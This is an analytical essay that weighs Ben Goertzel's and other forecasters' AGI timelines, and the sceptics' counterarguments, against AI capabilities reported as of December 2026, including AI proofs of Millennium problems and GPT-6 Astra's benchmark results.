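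In *Is the AI Singularity Coming?*, Steven Novella (2024), a neurologist who writes a sceptical blog, responded point by point to Goertzel's forecast of AGI in three to eight years. He accepted the idea of AGI in silicon but objected to Kurzweil's exponential curves, on which Goertzel relied. He noted that airliners are no faster than they were fifty years ago, and that the hydrogen economy people expected twenty years ago did not come. Some technologies hit obstacles or peak, so he thought each one needed its own analysis.

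Computing has kept improving for far longer than aircraft speeds did, so Kurzweil's curves were a reasonable guide to hardware, but Novella is right that they do not follow from any law of technology. He also found it damning that Goertzel admitted AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something". The admission seems healthier than that, since a forecaster ought to be able to say how he might be wrong, but it means Goertzel should have allowed for dates well beyond 2032. Novella's own guess was 20 to 30 years, or 2044 to 2054, close to what many AI researchers were forecasting at the time.

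### Climbing trees to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, objected to calling each new program a first step towards real intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell writes that journalists and companies have described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as such first steps. She lists four fallacies that make even experts overconfident, including the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum.

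Another fallacy is to think that whatever is easy for people must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests long before they could perceive and move like a one-year-old. He explained that people find perception and movement easy because these abilities have evolved over a billion years. Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer, said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated what goes on in that second. By the same reasoning, because people find mathematics so hard, they tend to overestimate how much general ability a machine shows by excelling at it.

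Mitchell takes a third fallacy from McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 performs part of understanding. The last fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. If people think with the help of their bodies and emotions, a computer with the processing power of a brain may still lack much of what makes a person intelligent. That would undermine the reasoning behind Kurzweil's date of 2029.

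AGI researchers agreed with Dreyfus about narrow AI. In 2014 Goertzel used the term "core AGI hypothesis" for the view that building a broadly intelligent system is different in kind from building a narrow one. He says most people at the AGI conferences have held some version of this view, which was a large part of their complaint against mainstream AI. AGI researchers also took some account of the body's role in intelligence, since Goertzel wanted his AI to learn by acting in a virtual world.

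Sceptics could raise the same objection to the AGI researchers' own projects. Novella found Hyperon the most convincing part of Goertzel's case because it linked specialised parts, as brains also seem to do. But he thought nobody knew whether linked narrow systems would become generally intelligent or "just be a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel". Goertzel's answer was cognitive synergy, which the fetch experiment had been too small to test.

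McDermott's complaint about names also applies to OpenCog. If the programmers had called its attention component G0034, the component would have run the same way, but fewer people would have assumed that it does what attention does in a human mind.

The monkey comparison is weaker than it sounds because people know roughly how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, but nobody had comparable measurements for AI. GPT-3 and Deep Blue both seemed like first steps. GPT-3 turned out to be an early version of the technology behind ChatGPT and far more general systems, while Deep Blue's methods remained useful mainly for chess. Dreyfus's argument gave no way to tell in advance which one really was a first step. His argument is a good reason to distrust a short timeline that rests on one impressive program, but it doesn't make any particular later date more likely.

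### A proof that learning is intractable

Only one of the sceptics' main arguments is a mathematical proof. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work it requires grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. If the proof is right, machine learning will never produce AGI in practice.

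Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has a supply of examples of human behaviour, each a situation paired with what a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those acceptable in s. The left-hand side is the chance that the program does something acceptable. The fraction on the right is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is acceptable, and ε(n) is a small margin that can shrink as the situations get larger. For example, if 2 of 10 behaviours are acceptable, random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeds 21 per cent of the time might be good enough. The engineer is also allowed to fail on most attempts to find such a program. Human-like intelligence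 surely requires much more than this, so if finding even such a program is intractable, building AGI must be too.

The proof links the engineer's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gets a supply of data with yes-or-no answers and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. A machine that could always learn from examples would make this easy, because one could run it on the data and test the program it produces on fresh examples. If that program did noticeably better than a coin toss, a perfect one would have to exist. But an earlier result shows that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so a machine that can always learn from examples cannot exist.

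Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The engineer only needs a machine that can learn from human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, which is far harder. That data might include the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is quick to run but designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. A person's chess moves, for example, at least have to follow the rules of chess.

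Guerzhoy points out that if the proof worked, it would work equally well for other learning tasks. Replacing "human-like behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, would give a proof that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which machines learned to do years ago. The same steps would even show that a machine cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

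The mistake resembles a misuse of the No Free Lunch theorem. No method can learn everything, but a method whose built-in assumptions suit the data can learn a great deal. Networks designed for images do well partly because their structure suits natural pictures. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that no method's assumptions suit it well enough.

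Guerzhoy considers whether the argument could be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including some that scramble information, so perhaps part of human behaviour is unlearnable. But people have limited working memory and usually write down the steps of a long calculation. If the data includes those steps, or a computer program for the same algorithm, the learning task may become much easier. If the data leaves out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, the task is impossible but no longer interesting, since a person without the key could not do it either.

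Guerzhoy's objection invalidates the proof as it stands. He does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like cognition, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning from data, so it would not automatically rule out the designs of Goertzel and Wang, who intended to supply much of a mind's structure themselves.

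### What current methods lack

Other sceptics criticise only the methods that AI companies use. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". He takes into account how much a system already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new task is from the old ones. By this measure, a child who understands a new kind of puzzle after two examples may be more intelligent than a model that solves it after a million.

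Mitchell described in 2021 how deep networks could get the right answers for the wrong reasons. A network trained on photographs might recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on and then miss a cow on a beach. She argued that such systems often failed to learn abstract concepts they could apply to new situations. Marcus had made a similar point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Charades is easy for people, but it requires acting, language and an idea of what other people are thinking, and he considered it much harder for AI than Go.

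Roitblat (2025) argues that language models carry an "anthropogenic debt" because people choose the problems, put them into a well-structured form, design the network and supply the training data, leaving the model only simple computations. He adds that some problems need an insight, a new way of seeing the problem, which no available method can provide.

Goertzel largely agreed with the sceptics on this point. In 2023 he argued that incremental improvements to language models would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He said their weaknesses include making up facts, limited reasoning over many steps and a lack of fundamental creativity. He considers these models narrow AI that does not look narrow because the tasks they can do cover roughly what people have put on the internet, and he calls them "closed-scope". People now do and describe online many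 things that no one could do a hundred years ago, and he thinks a system limited to what the internet contains could not have invented them.

Goertzel and critics such as Marcus therefore held similar views of language models but drew opposite conclusions about dates. Goertzel could stay optimistic because he was counting on another method, Hyperon, and the sceptics' evidence about deep learning cannot show that Hyperon will fail. But it does weaken his case, as Novella noticed, because Goertzel admitted that language models were not themselves on a path to AGI and then cited their rapid progress as a reason to expect AGI soon. Their success can still help indirectly, by attracting money and talent or by providing better tools, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if he thought the models themselves could become AGI.

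The objection about reasoning is also much weaker now than when these critics made it. Systems built around language models now solve research-level mathematics, which takes many steps of reliable reasoning. Those who still doubt the method can point to other weaknesses, such as a model's inability to keep learning from experience. Marcus made his doubts testable by agreeing to a public bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten specific tasks.

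Roitblat's criticism also applies to Goertzel's work, since the programmers of the fetch experiment had set up much of the problem for the agent. Every AI system so far has depended on people in this way, so that dependence alone cannot show which method will fail. A better test would be whether newer systems need less human help than older ones with equally difficult problems.

### Who gains from a near date

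Some critics think the forecast dates are early because early dates attract funding. Hanna and Bender describe AGI as a vague promise of abundance that lets technology executives collect billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They quote Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank, who said at the January 2025 launch of Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure investment programme, that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Goertzel also had an interest in early dates, since for most of his career he was trying to raise money to build the system he was forecasting.

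For a long time, though, academics had the opposite incentive. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in her job applications. A researcher who privately expected AGI in fifteen years had good reason to keep quiet about it, so some of the late dates predicted in that period may be as unreliable as the early ones.

A forecast is less informative when the forecaster has a motive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. A disinterested expert would predict it 60 per cent of the time if it were coming and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. This expert's prediction multiplies the odds by six, from 1:4 to 6:4, so the investor should raise the chance to 60 per cent. An expert who is raising money might predict AGI 90 per cent of the time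 if it were coming and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. That expert's prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance to 27 per cent.

The investor should hardly change her mind in the second case, but she has not learned that AGI is far away. To judge that, she would need to look at the system's design or at what it can already do. Critics can also gain from their opinions. Hanna and Bender's article recommends their own book, *The AI Con*, but that is no better a reason to reject their argument than Goertzel's need for money is to reject his.

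## How do the forecasts compare with what AI can do in December 2026?

Respondents to a survey at the 2009 AGI conference estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade test, passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. These milestones are a fairer standard than most definitions of AGI because the organisers chose them long before anyone had an AI product to defend. By December 2026, AI had passed the third-grade test and a short version of the Turing test. It had also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but it had not surpassed people overall.

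### School problems and conversation

The 2009 question was when a machine would pass an online test for third graders, who are eight or nine years old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score on a standard set of grade-school word problems as 92 per cent, so AI had reached this milestone by 2023 at the latest. The respondent who expected a machine to pass before any machine was as intelligent as a third grader was right, because GPT-4 could do a child's homework but did not learn from lessons as a child would.

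*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known recent Turing test. Each participant exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Participants who could not tell the difference would pick the machine 50 per cent of the time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56 per cent with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent.

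The 2009 organisers had told respondents to think of an hour-long conversation instead, and a longer test is harder to pass. If an interrogator has a 10 per cent chance of noticing something wrong in any five minutes, the machine gets through five minutes 90 per cent of the time, but gets through an hour, or twelve such stretches, only 28 per cent of the time. AI had reached the short form of the milestone by 2025, but Jones and Bergen's result leaves the hour-long form undecided.

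According to AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020 and 50 per cent by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 20 per cent by 2025. If the short version of the test counts, the AGI researchers were somewhat too cautious, but a result with a 20 per cent chance should not have astonished them.

### Nobel-quality science

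There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems it named in 2000. People had solved only one of them before 2026. AI systems produced proofs of two more between September and November 2026.

One of these concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force pushing it is smooth. The solution is a vortex that stretches as it spirals inward. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

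About 10,000 AI agents worked together on this proof and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newly released model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the agents' strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, but the combined force was too rough to satisfy the Clay Institute's conditions. The agents made it smooth. OpenAI's staff also helped by giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moving agents over from other problems, and passing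 the best ideas between groups.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was an even more important open problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

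Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The older proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had done. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

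According to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions in October to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average allotment of three hours of computing per problem on its professional service.

In mathematics, AI reached the Nobel-quality milestone in September 2026. The 2009 question was whether AI could produce prize-winning science, and it did not require AI to work without human guidance. Laboratory science differs because a computer can check a proof but cannot check by logic alone whether a drug works. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity among the results of ten days in November, and physicists will need experiments or observations to decide whether it is true.

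The respondent who expected AI to do Nobel-quality science before passing the Turing test must have seemed eccentric in 2009, but that order may turn out to be right if the test has to last an hour.

### Superhuman, but only in places

The 2009 respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones. They apparently saw it as the last stage of a single progression. AI instead became superhuman at some tasks while it was still unreliable at others that an ordinary office worker can do.

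Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. If Astra made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, the second figure would be 12 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 3.9 hours. The reported figure is less than a third of that, which suggests that Astra fails at many fairly short tasks even though it finishes some very long ones.

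Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco run by AI. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Many human shopkeepers lose money too, so one shop is weak evidence, but a person with no gift for mathematics would usually avoid these mistakes.

VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. AI had therefore not reached the superhuman milestone by December 2026, at least if the milestone refers to intelligence in general.

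### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era and thought people might later see Astra as the model that began it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI. According to Huxiu, when a journalist asked whether this was a formal announcement of AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

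Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less guarded, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definitions, and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat."

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since Turing. Besides its near-perfect mathematics score, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On office work, it scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a multi-step workflow.

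The Society found no direct results for Astra on several other proposed tests. It had only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. Its list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine does the jobs people are paid to do. Scores on written questions are weak evidence of how a machine would do on either. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the Society concluded the published evidence did not show Astra to be AGI, and rightly adds that the lack of a test does not show that Astra lacks the ability.

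The Society also distinguished Astra from the stronger, unreleased OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. This distinction matters for judging Brockman's claim about Astra, but it matters less for judging Goertzel's forecasts, which concerned whether AGI would exist anywhere, even if customers couldn't buy it.

Forrester, a consultancy, took the opposite view and classified Astra as barely competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. But its analysts conceded that the learning they had seen lasted only for a session and that collaboration was unreliable.

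Goertzel was not persuaded either. He told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is stronger evidence than the same remark would be from Marcus, because Goertzel had forecast AGI for 25 years and had a strong incentive to say he had been right.

Huxiu argues that so much disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because nobody would dispute it if it had. But someone who defines AGI by economic output and someone who defines it by speed of learning could disagree indefinitely about the same machine, however capable it became.

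### One test with two scores

The most disputed result was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's system.

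Astra played the same games in both setups. In the standard setup, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapted setup also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, but were at least 96.7 per cent with the adapted one, even when it used no extra reasoning. The lower scores were therefore probably due more to trouble keeping track of what it had learned than to an inability to understand the games.

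Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that the adapted setup is proprietary software and unavailable to rival developers. That makes it a poor way to compare companies. But the higher score seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* makes the same comparison with human memory.

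With the adapted setup, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. Sceptics had often said that machines need far more experience than people to learn something new. ARC Prize had expected this difference to persist, but it did not hold in these games.

ARC Prize still did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and its games are small worlds with fixed rules. It also thinks a real AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup. Huxiu adds that Astra invented useful notations for the games but discarded them afterwards, so it could not build on them in later tasks.

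### The ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage had agreed on a different test. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Using a completely separate system for each task would not count. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage would break even on average if the chance of success were 20,000/22,000, or 91 per cent, so he was very confident.

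An ordinary adult might do four of the tasks: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies, and learn a new video game. Two require professional skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The remaining four would be hard even for the most accomplished people: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

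*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a post that Marcus wrote soon after Astra's launch, saying that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. By December this claim was harder to defend. Astra's translation of the Navier–Stokes proof is very close to the last task, although the bet requires a system to translate 20 out of 20 proofs from different areas. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of progress on the task of learning new video games, but its games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

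The judges could reasonably decide that the Navier–Stokes proof does not count as a Nobel-calibre discovery. The bet allows roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks for each task, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the company's effort used several million dollars of computing. The discovery must also involve little or no human help, a condition the Riemann proof would have trouble meeting.

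Literary writing looks further away. In *AI #196*, from late November, thezvi still called AI remarkably bad at writing. But Brundage could win the bet even if AI failed at both the books and the screenplays, as long as it managed the other eight tasks.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The objection has some force, because an ordinary adult could do perhaps four of the ten. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if AI matched an ordinary adult at everything, though a win would be good evidence that AGI has arrived.

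### Goertzel's dates

Goertzel gave 2016 as the date for a positive Singularity, on the condition that people really tried. People can still argue about whether that condition was met, but nothing like a Singularity had happened by then, under any definition. The most famous AI of that year was AlphaGo, which played Go.

The forecast of 2020 looks more accurate than one might expect. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and it could attempt a very wide range of tasks described to it in words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to when machines acquired language, could say that Goertzel was almost exactly right. Goertzel could not say so himself without contradicting his view that language models are narrow AI. He also spoke in 2007 of *powerful* AGI, and GPT-3 did not meet that description.

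As of 6 December 2026, Goertzel's half-joking date of 8 December was two days away, and it had held up surprisingly well. When he named it in 2018, another speaker in the same light-hearted round guessed that human-level AI would take 50 years, and Robitzski quotes a UN official who saw no sign that AGI was anywhere near. Eight years later, the president of a leading AI company said publicly that for him AGI was already here. But Goertzel meant human-level AI, and given his opinion of Astra, the date will almost certainly fail by his standard. His serious forecast from the same conference runs until 2028.

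### His predictions for 2026

In January 2026, Goertzel made nine predictions for the year. His best was that AI would contribute to longstanding open problems in mathematics, "possibly including progress on" the Millennium problems. AI later solved two of the Millennium problems, so his prediction was right but, unusually for him, too cautious.

Other forecasts on the same question were too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but a different OpenAI model solved one about eight months after his deadline, so his short timeline was still much closer to the truth than most alternatives.

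Goertzel's other predictions are harder to score because he worded them loosely. He expected robots to narrow the gap between factories and homes "substantially", and "real progress" in translating languages that have little presence online. A year of ordinary work in either field might be enough to fulfil his prediction. He also predicted AI agents that could genuinely help manage organisations. The shop in San Francisco is weak evidence against that, at least for unsupervised agents.

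He wrote that an AGI breakthrough in 2026 was possible but not probable, and that scaling up existing language models was unlikely to produce one. This forecast was reasonable. If AGI has not arrived by the end of December, the outcome will favor his forecast, though AGI's arrival would not have proved it wrong, since he had called a breakthrough possible.

### Scoring the sceptics

Counting how many of each side's dates have failed by now would be unfair to the optimists, because only their forecasts can fail before AGI arrives. A forecast of 2016 failed when that year passed without AGI, but a forecast of "more than 50 years" made in 2006 can fail only if AGI arrives before 2056.

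A forecast of "never" is even harder to score, because no amount of waiting could confirm it. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute someone at the AI@50 conference who voted "never" because machines have no feelings, though it does refute someone who thought machines would never do original mathematics.

Scott Aaronson's 2008 guess of "many more centuries or millennia" for human-level AI looks very bad, though it is not refuted either. In *AI #196*, thezvi summarises Aaronson's reaction to the recent proofs as "HOLY SHIT", repeated several times. Someone who expects human-level AI to take centuries of slow work should not expect machines to solve problems like these after eighteen years.

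The surveys, with medians from 2042 to 2061, are in a better position than Aaronson, because these were dates for a 50 per cent chance and the respondents allowed for earlier arrival. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, between their dates for a 10 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of machines that could do most professions, people at the AGI conferences raised the probability by about 2.2 percentage points a year, and the most cited AI authors by about 1.5. If such machines arrive in 2028, the AGI researchers will have given that year a probability about 1.4 times as high as the most cited authors did, which would count only slightly in their favour.

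The choice of definition changes the verdicts much more. The table uses three:

- A loose definition requires a system that can attempt nearly any intellectual task someone describes in words. AI met it between 2020, the year of GPT-3, and 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI was here.
- The middle definition is OpenAI's, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's results on office tasks suggest that AI had not met it in September 2026. Newer models have probably come closer.
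- The strict definition is ARC Prize's, the ability to acquire any skill a person can as efficiently as a person can. AI has not met it.

| Forecast | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2001: about 2005 | At least 15 years too early | Wrong | Wrong |
| Goertzel, 2006: 2016, with a real effort | Four to seven years too early | Date missed, condition disputed | Date missed, condition disputed |
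| Goertzel, 2007: 2020, with a funded effort | Right, or up to three years too early | Date missed, condition not met | Date missed, condition not met |
| Goertzel, 2018: within ten years | Right | Open until 2028 | Open until 2028 |
| Goertzel, 2018: 8 December 2026, half a joke | Three to six years too late | Almost certainly wrong | Almost certainly wrong |
| Goertzel, spring 2026: 2029, give or take | Overtaken before he made it | Open | Open |
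| Legg, 2011: 50 per cent by 2028 | Right side of even odds | Open | Open |
| AGI conferences, 2012: 50 per cent by 2040 | Somewhat too cautious | Open | Open |
| AI@50, 2006: more than 50 years | Wrong | Open until 2056 | Open until 2056 |
| AI@50, 2006: never | Wrong | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| AI Impacts surveys, 2016 and 2022: 50 per cent by 2061 and 2059 | Much too cautious | Open | Open |
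| AI Impacts surveys, 2023 and 2024: 50 per cent by 2047 and 2042 | Overtaken before the replies | Open | Open |
| Novella, 2024: 2044 to 2054 | Overtaken before he made it | Open | Open |

The table is a little unfair to people who had a particular definition in mind. The AI Impacts respondents were forecasting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the loose column does not show that they misjudged the question they answered. But whether AGI researchers were right depends on the definition. Under the loose one, Goertzel's 2007 date was excellent and nearly all the sceptics were wrong. Under the other two, he has missed every date that has passed, while none of the sceptics in the table has missed one yet.

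### What forecasters expect now

The most recent forecasts give much earlier dates than the old survey medians. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

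Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. If that is correct, progress could accelerate, because better AI would help build the next version. Much of the forecast depends on this estimate, so it needs to be accurate. In October, thezvi noted in *AI #190* that others' forecasts for self-improving AI also kept getting shorter and were moving into 2027.

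The expert panels are more divided. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 in the spring, before Astra and the two Millennium proofs. In October, nearly half the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed or would within two years. The two groups answered different questions, and the institute's set a much higher standard, but the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap of more than twenty years. Some of it probably comes from events between the two surveys and from who chose to answer an online poll.

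Shapira lists Goertzel's date for human-level AGI as 2029. In 2007, hardly anyone in AI would have given a date as early as his, but he is now among the more cautious of the people who expect AGI soon. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives roughly even odds of something more demanding than his human-level AGI before 2028.

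## Was lack of money and effort the reason AGI did not come sooner?

Goertzel's dates of 2016 and 2020 for AGI depended on a serious effort to build it. The lack of such an effort excuses his missed dates only if the effort would have worked.

Between 2006 and 2010, Goertzel argued that about a decade of funding could suffice, either for a dozen or so of the right people or for many independent teams. In April 2007, Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* made this sound much grander, reporting his claim that an effort in the style of the Manhattan Project could produce general AI in less than a decade. The original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, far more than the dozen or so in Goertzel's smaller proposal.

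### The price of an artificial toddler

The most exact version of the claim is a budget Goertzel published in October 2010 in *what would it take to move rapidly*. He wanted ten AI developers, five programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines, five people for robotics, five for virtual worlds, and five for testing, documentation and administration. With himself, Pennachin and a business manager, that made 33 people. At $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover an office and "a powerful arsenal of hardware". Five years would cost $25 million, or as little as $10 million outside the United States.

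Goertzel's goal for this money was an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly a small child's general intelligence in a robot or virtual body, rather than human-level AGI. His best guess was that it would take five years, but he allowed for anything from three to eight. He told a reader that getting from there to a prize-winning AGI scientist might not take much longer, but he did not estimate what that stage would cost.

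Three years later, Goertzel (2013), in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, asked the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, for $80 million to employ 80 people for eight years. Goertzel predicted that after five years the system would have the general intelligence of a child aged three to five. After three more, it would match an adult, do scientific research on its own and pass college classes. The estimated cost of reaching the child's level had risen from $25 million to about $45 million, and the estimated time was still five years.

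In October 2010, Goertzel estimated that "maybe 40%" of the work was done, the same share as in early 2007. Lack of money is a plausible reason, and he explained that the needs of paying customers had largely determined which parts the team built. But the estimate would also have stayed the same if the team kept finding more work to do as it understood the problem better. In that case, more money would have helped less than he expected.

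Goertzel admitted that several problems, each hard enough for a doctoral thesis, still stood between the design and a working system, but he thought all the parts were very likely to work. If there were ten such parts, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten would work would be about 35 per cent. If a second team also tried each part independently, the chance that at least one team would succeed with a given part would rise to 99 per cent, and the chance of a complete system to about 90 per cent.

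That is a good argument for paying many teams, but only if a failure is bad luck that another team could avoid. If a part fails because nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, a second team will fail for the same reason.

### What the people at AGI-09 thought money would do

Goertzel's colleagues did not think money was the main obstacle. The 2009 conference survey also asked for dates assuming massive new funding, and AI Impacts reports that respondents' dates changed by only a few years. It says the sum was $100 billion, though some respondents saw $1 billion because of a typing error. Goertzel and colleagues describe it as $100 billion a year.

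In 2010, Goertzel budgeted $5 million a year for his project. At that rate, $100 billion a year would pay for 20,000 such projects, and even the mistaken figure of $1 billion would pay for 200. Anyone who believed that his team lacked only money should therefore have moved their predicted date for AGI much earlier, unless they expected the money to go to the wrong people.

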